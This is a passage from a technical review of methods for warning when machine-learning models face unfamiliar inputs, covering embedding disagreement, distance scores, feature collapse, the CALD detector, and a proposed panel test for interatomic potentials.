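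Comparing embeddings instead of predictions does not remove the problem. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) proposed judging how reliable an input's embedding is by how many of its neighbours are the same across several pretrained models. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar score on image models. It measured the share of an image's 50 nearest neighbours that one model had in common with the others, then compared disagreement with the errors of a classifier trained on that model's embeddings.

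Across nine datasets, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between disagreement and error was only 0.18. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.18 means that in a random pair of images, the one with more disagreement has the larger error 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ma and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the disagreement from one model's embedding, so that users would not have to run the other models. With CLIP embeddings, the correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was about 0.74 on ordinary photographs. It was lowest, at 0.39, on images with the heaviest added noise, where a warning would be most useful.

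### Signals from a single model

A single model can show several possible warning signs. Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar photographs can have larger embeddings than familiar ones, so embedding size is a poor sign. Sparsity rises with difficulty in some language models, but the effect is noisy for single inputs. Effective rank describes a batch of inputs and can be low just because the inputs are alike. Intrinsic dimension was about the same for crystals and molecules in the MIT study, so it would have given no warning there.

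Distance from the training embeddings is more promising. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much familiar embeddings vary in each direction:

*d*(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)],

where *z* is the new embedding, and *μ* and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training embeddings. Suppose the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A new embedding one unit from the mean has a distance of 0.1 if it lies along the first axis and 10 if it lies along the second. Other scores use the distance to the nearest training embeddings, or the part of the new embedding that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

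Flagging inputs by their distance from familiar ones might have worked in the MIT study, even though the models agreed. In a map of one Orb V3 model's embeddings, Edamadaka and colleagues found that crystals with low errors formed one cluster and molecules with higher errors extended well outside it. But distance alone does not show that information is missing, since Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear functions well to inputs far from their training data.

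Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a distant embedding nor an uncertain prediction necessarily means that an input is unfamiliar. Detection scores based on distance or uncertainty therefore make errors, which they argue larger models and more data do not remove. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the embeddings of those inputs still contain the information the task needs.

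### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

Distance scores cannot detect feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input gets the same embedding as a familiar one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) credits van Amersfoort and colleagues with describing it in 2020. Suppose a network separates two classes of points using only their first coordinate, so its embedding is *h*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In training, the second coordinate always lies between −1 and 1. The unfamiliar input (2, 50) then has the same embedding as the familiar input (2, 0), so any score calculated from the embedding is the same for both.

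A network can perform well on familiar data even when its representation has collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) demonstrates collapse on a toy dataset of two crescents, where the networks it compares perform equally well, so test accuracy cannot be used to tell which of them has collapsed.

The usual remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances between inputs. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires that, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

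*L*₁ *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂ *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are positive constants. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains them as limits on how far the network may shrink or stretch distances. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the lower limit prevents collapse and the upper limit stops meaningless changes, such as slight noise, from moving the embedding too far. The network in the example breaks the lower limit, because two inputs 50 units apart have embeddings zero units apart.

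*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes two common ways to impose the constraint. One penalises the network during training if its embedding changes too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. The other, spectral normalisation, limits the weights in residual layers, which compute *x* + *g*(*x*). If the limit keeps *g* from changing by more than *c* times the change in its input, with *c* below 1, then

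‖(*x* + *g*(*x*)) − (*x*′ + *g*(*x*′))‖ ≥ (1 − *c*) ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors for successive layers multiply. With *c* = 0.5 and ten layers, the distance between two inputs could shrink to as little as 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its original value. Real networks may preserve distances much better than this worst case.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested remedies for feature collapse on image datasets. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to also reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

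The constraint also depends on a suitable distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that this is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. For example, rotating a molecule moves its atoms but should leave an invariant embedding unchanged, so the distance would have to ignore rotation. The embedding's size is another limit. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 numbers, and no continuous function can give every such image its own embedding of 2,048 numbers. The constraint can therefore hold only for a restricted set of images, such as realistic photographs, and an unfamiliar input may lie outside that set.

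### Why the best detector depends on the representation

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores on image classifiers trained on four datasets. It sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images according to CLIP, a separate image-text model. No type of score was best throughout.

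| Test images | Best scores for a convolutional network (VGG-13) | Best scores for a fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | scores from the class outputs | mixed |
| Middle | mostly distances to class averages or boundaries | mostly reconstruction error |
| Far | distances to class averages, boundaries or neighbours | mostly the part outside the main directions |

The convolutional networks' representations had undergone more neural collapse than the transformers'. On one measure, where 0 means that the output weights line up perfectly with the class averages, the convolutional networks scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers 0.85 to 1.27. Distances to class averages and boundaries work better when classes are compact and aligned with the output weights, so the difference in collapse could explain the pattern, but so could the transformers' different architecture and pretraining.

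Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to use collapse measurements alone to predict which detectors would work well. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for each ResNet-18 network. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single detector did. This comparison favours the shortlist, because it contained about eight of the 22 detectors and only the best one's score counted. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer baseline, and the predicted shortlists improved on them by 36% for near and middle images and 65% for far ones. On vision transformers and ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

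### Forcing a model to disagree with itself

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) uses disagreement but needs only one model. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues designed it for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which make predictions from tables (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). A PFN reads labelled rows together with new rows and predicts the new labels in one pass, without changing its weights. The two networks in the study, TabPFN and TabICL, learned to do this from millions of synthetic tables.

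The method has five steps:

1. Set aside an anchor, a small set of familiar rows with known labels.
2. Draw a batch of 128 other familiar rows and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Retrain the decoder, the part of the network that turns embeddings into predictions, for 50 steps. The training rewards correct answers on the anchor and answers that differ from the recorded predictions on the batch.
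4. Note the loss on the anchor, restore the original weights and repeat with other familiar batches, for 50 rounds in all.
5. Do the same with a batch of unknown origin, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the losses from the familiar batches.

The retraining minimises *L*_anchor + *L*_batch. The first term is the usual classification loss. With *C* classes and a recorded prediction *ŷ* for each row *x*, the second is the average over the batch of

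[1/(*C* − 1)] Σ_{*c* ≠ *ŷ*} −log *q*(*c* | *x*),

where *q*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to class *c*. This term falls as the network moves probability from its original answer to the others.

A low anchor loss is a reason for an alarm because it suggests that the decoder can disagree on the batch while still answering correctly on the anchor. Suppose the decoder's score is *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ and the anchor has the embedding (1, 0), so its score is *w*₁. If a familiar batch has the same embedding and label, correct answers on the anchor require a high *w*₁, but disagreement on the batch requires a low one, and this conflict keeps the anchor loss high. If an unfamiliar batch has the embedding (0, 1), the decoder can change its answers there by adjusting *w*₂, which doesn't affect the anchor's score, so the anchor loss can fall.

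In the same example, CALD would fail to raise an alarm if the unfamiliar inputs had the same embedding as the anchor, as in feature collapse, because the batch would then behave like a familiar one.

With *K* familiar batches and a threshold at the lowest fraction *α* of their losses, the chance of a false alarm on another familiar batch is at most

*α* + 1/(*K* + 1) = 0.05 + 1/51 = 0.07.

The bound applies only if the settings are fixed in advance, so it does not cover the main results of Nguyen and colleagues, who chose the learning rate for each dataset partly from batches already known to be unfamiliar. With a fixed learning rate, false alarms averaged 6.4% to 6.8% under four test conditions, and average detection hardly changed, but detection got much worse on a few datasets. For TabICL on a shift between two versions of CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking an unfamiliar batch as more suspicious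 than a familiar one fell from 99.6% to 76.9%.

### Results on harmful and harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets of tables, images and text, after converting the images and text to embeddings. They called a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and benign otherwise, which gave seven of each. A good detector should raise an alarm only for the harmful shifts. These are averages of the rates they report for each dataset.

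| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Probability of the most likely class | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |

Nearest-neighbour distance detected most harmful shifts but also flagged most benign ones, so it mainly detected that the data had changed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD best balances detecting harmful shifts against avoiding false alarms. The averages support this for TabICL but not for TabPFN, where GradOrth detected almost the same share of harmful shifts as CALD with fewer false alarms.

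Even TabICL's advantage over the simple probability score depends on one dataset, Adult Income, where accuracy rose after the shift. On that dataset, CALD never raised an alarm and the probability score always did. Without it, the share of benign batches that raised no alarm was 50% for CALD and 52% for the probability score. CALD's result on Adult Income was also partly luck. The anchor loss separated familiar from shifted batches perfectly, but it rose instead of falling, and the test does not flag a rise.

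It helped more when Nguyen and colleagues also required the network's confidence to have dropped before raising an alarm. For TabPFN with a fixed learning rate, the share of benign shifts that raised no alarm increased from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. However, this condition would suppress correct alarms if a network stayed confident while making errors.

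### Measured collapse and a theorem that did not apply

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced a growing share of a batch's familiar rows with unfamiliar ones and measured the embeddings' average distance from the batch's centre. On Covertype, a forest dataset with a severe shift, this distance shrank by a factor of 2.1 for TabPFN and 1.5 for TabICL. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images with a milder shift, it shrank by 19% for TabPFN and 10% for TabICL.

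They call this feature collapse, but van Amersfoort and colleagues described unfamiliar embeddings landing on familiar ones, whereas here the unfamiliar embeddings only draw closer to one another. This is direct evidence of the kind of shrinkage that the MIT group could not rule out for potentials because it had rescaled its embeddings. Some of the shrinkage may come from the inputs, though, since the Covertype shift separates forest plots by elevation and the unfamiliar plots may be more alike than the familiar ones.

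A second measure, the similarity between the batch's embeddings and the anchor's, fell on Covertype from 0.94 to 0.54 for TabPFN and from 0.86 to 0.54 for TabICL. This is weaker evidence of collapse because Nguyen and colleagues first subtracted the average unfamiliar embedding from every embedding. That centers the unfamiliar cluster on zero, where its members point in many directions, so their similarity to the anchor would fall even if the cluster had not shrunk.

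By the theorem behind CALD, the anchor loss is lower on average for unfamiliar batches if the training steps are small and *ε* < *γ*/*B*. Here *ε* measures how much the batch's embeddings overlap with the anchor's, *γ* measures how strongly a familiar batch interferes with learning the anchor, and *B* combines several limits on the network. Nguyen and colleagues report that this inequality failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. *ε* was at least 0.497, while *γ*/*B* never exceeded 0.0083 and was negative on eight datasets.

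The theorem therefore does not explain why CALD works on these datasets, but the proposed mechanism still might. Nguyen and colleagues measured the interference directly during retraining and found that, as predicted, it was stronger for familiar batches on nine of the ten datasets. The two datasets with the weakest or reversed effect were also the two where anchor losses barely differed between familiar and unfamiliar batches.

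CALD cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same, and neither can any other method that uses only inputs. When Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the labels, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets detection stayed within 0.03 of its level without a shift. For potentials, a change in the reference calculations, such as from PBE to ωB97M-V, would also be undetectable without new labels.

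CALD is also slow. With 50 training steps, one batch takes 8.4 seconds for TabPFN and 2.8 seconds for TabICL on a high-end processor, compared with at most 0.67 seconds for the other detectors. Ten steps perform nearly as well on most datasets.

### Using labelled structures to decide which potential to trust

Labels can reveal errors that all the models share. In *Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used labels to decide when to accept a potential's prediction. They wanted to label a large collection of materials at the accuracy of r²SCAN, a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical approximation, without running it on every structure. They ran it on about 18,000 structures and compared the results with predictions from ten existing potentials, called teachers.

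Luo and colleagues trained a model based on decision trees to predict whether each teacher's prediction for a structure would be acceptable, meaning that its energy error was below 0.1 eV per atom and its largest force error was below 1 eV/Å. Of the model's 216 inputs, 177 describe the structure, including its elements, density and distances between atoms. Five identify the teacher, and 34 describe the teachers' predictions, mainly how much they disagree. The system then chooses the teacher with the highest predicted chance of success, or rejects the structure if no teacher's chance is high enough.

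| Teachers | Structures accepted (coverage) | Accepted predictions that met the standard (precision) | Anomalous structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.49% | 90.22% | 49 |
| 3 | 79.69% | 91.42% | 22 |
| 5 | 77.44% | 92.81% | 3 |
| 8 | 79.71% | 90.93% | 20 |

Five teachers gave the highest precision, and Luo and colleagues suggest that weaker teachers added noise to the measures of disagreement. One teacher achieved most of this precision, falling short by less than three percentage points. Even with five, about 1,000 of the 13,939 accepted predictions missed the standard.

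Luo and colleagues warn that agreement does not guarantee correctness and that several potentials may fail on the same structures. Their system can learn to recognize such failures because it also uses structural descriptions and true labels. If all five teachers agreed on compounds of some element but were usually wrong, the system would learn from labelled examples to reject those compounds. It cannot learn this for kinds of structure missing from the labelled set, in which 95% of structures have at most 28 atoms.

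The system accepted only 38% of a larger collection of 7.7 million structures, about half the rate in the labelled set. Acceptance ranged from about 18% in some parts of the collection to above 90% in others. The labelled set contained very few repeated snapshots of the same material, so it may not represent the larger collection, in which case the precision of 92.81% may not hold there.

The accepted labels were still useful. A small potential pretrained on them had an energy error of 0.074 eV per atom on 2,000 new structures, compared with 1.634 for the same design without pretraining. Pretraining on the same structures without the teachers' labels gave errors of 1.027 and 1.375. These comparisons do not show how much rejecting structures helped, because the labels differed too.

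### Predicting poor transfer from familiar data

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs that appear before a model sees any unfamiliar input. They trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then tested how well linear probes on the frozen embeddings could recognise new classes. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly on the new classes.

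Two properties of the familiar embeddings predicted the difference. Effective dimension measures how many directions matter for separating the classes, and effective utility, which lies between 0 and 1, falls when a network compresses each class excessively. With *P* classes, dimension *D*, utility *Ψ* and relative spread *R* within each class, the number of randomly chosen directions needed to separate the classes is about

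*N* = *P D* / [*Ψ* (1 + 1/*R*²)].

For two classes with *D* = 10, *Ψ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, *N* is 11. A higher dimension makes the familiar classes harder to separate in this way, yet it predicted better recognition of new classes. This fits the earlier evidence that a network can discard features that are not needed for its own classes. Sparsity and accuracy on the familiar classes were weaker and less consistent predictors.

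Chou and colleagues then tested these measures on pairs of ImageNet models with the same architecture but older and newer weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The weights with higher dimension and utility did better on a new dataset in 92 of 126 cases (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in about 32% of the same cases. Chou and colleagues report 37.22% for that method, but their figure appears to cover more architectures.

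However, the geometric measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures in those cases. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 cases, only seven fewer than the measures, so the test is weak evidence about whether geometry itself identifies the better model. On the two largest vision transformers, the measures were right in only five of 18 cases.

The finding does not extend to familiar objects in corrupted images, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. It also applies only to models with similar accuracy, since untrained networks have high dimension but generalise poorly. For potentials, which predict energies instead of classes, the measures would need new definitions. They could help a user choose a model but not identify which inputs it will fail on.

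### A proposed test with a panel of models

In the MIT results, potentials grouped by training data on familiar crystals, but on unfamiliar molecules they grouped by architecture and had low information imbalance. This suggests a more specific warning sign than agreement alone. Researchers could look for this change in a panel of models, then use a few labels to check what it means. The following test is a proposal based on that evidence, not an established method.

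The panel should contain at least two architectures, each trained separately on the same two datasets. The MIT study includes a suitable set of four models, which are small versions of eSEN and EqV2 trained on either OMat24 or MPtrj. All four have 30 to 31 million parameters, so differences in size should have little effect.

The first step is to calculate the information imbalance between every pair of models, in both directions, on many familiar batches and on the new batch. The batches must contain the same number of inputs, because the lowest possible score depends on that number. Each comparison should also use structures of similar size and composition, so that differences in those properties do not produce the agreement.

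Next, compare two kinds of pair, as in this invented example.

| Average information imbalance | Familiar batch | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different architecture | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Same architecture, different training data | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| First value divided by second | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The models group by training data when the ratio is below 1 and by architecture when it is above 1. The ratios from the familiar batches can set the alarm threshold, as the anchor losses do in CALD. The same bound on false alarms would apply, provided the procedure is fixed in advance and a new familiar batch is interchangeable with the earlier ones.

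The last step is to obtain correct energies for a random sample of the new structures. The sample is random because using a model to select its own test cases can hide its errors, as happened when Wong and Yang used a model to select training data. These energies then serve as labels for the probe test proposed earlier for OMol25, which is run on each model's embeddings with the same baseline of composition and size.

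| Model's own predictions | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | any result | the alarm was false for this task |
| poor | clearly better than the baseline | the embedding is informative, but the output layer does not use it well |
| poor | no better than the baseline | the information is missing or the probe cannot read it |

In the second case, a new output layer may be enough. In the third, researchers would need to run a probe on individual atoms before collecting new training data or changing the architecture.

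Computing the labels will probably take the most work. A linear probe on a 128-entry embedding can fit about 128 labels perfectly, even random ones, so a reliable test may need several hundred quantum-mechanical calculations. Limiting the probe to the directions with the most variance would reduce that number but could discard a faint, useful signal. Comparing neighbours also takes a lot of computation, since 50,000 structures form about 1.25 billion pairs for each model, although using smaller batches would greatly reduce this.

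The panel could also miss a loss of information. Image networks disagree more on moderately unusual images, while potentials seem to agree more on very unfamiliar molecules. If the same models show both patterns, information imbalance could rise and then fall back through its normal value as inputs become less familiar, so some unfamiliar inputs would look normal. The ratio might change more steadily, but nobody has measured it across gradual shifts. An average over a batch can also hide a few unfamiliar structures among many familiar ones.

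False alarms are also possible. Language models can group by architecture even on ordinary words, so in other fields the ratio may already be above 1 on familiar inputs. Models may also agree because they all represent the new inputs well. Edamadaka and colleagues consider a model general only if it performs well and agrees with other strong models, and the panel likewise needs labels to measure performance.

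A labelled sample that contains only neutral molecules cannot reveal an error that affects only ions. A probe that succeeds on average may still fail on a rare kind of structure that the sample missed.
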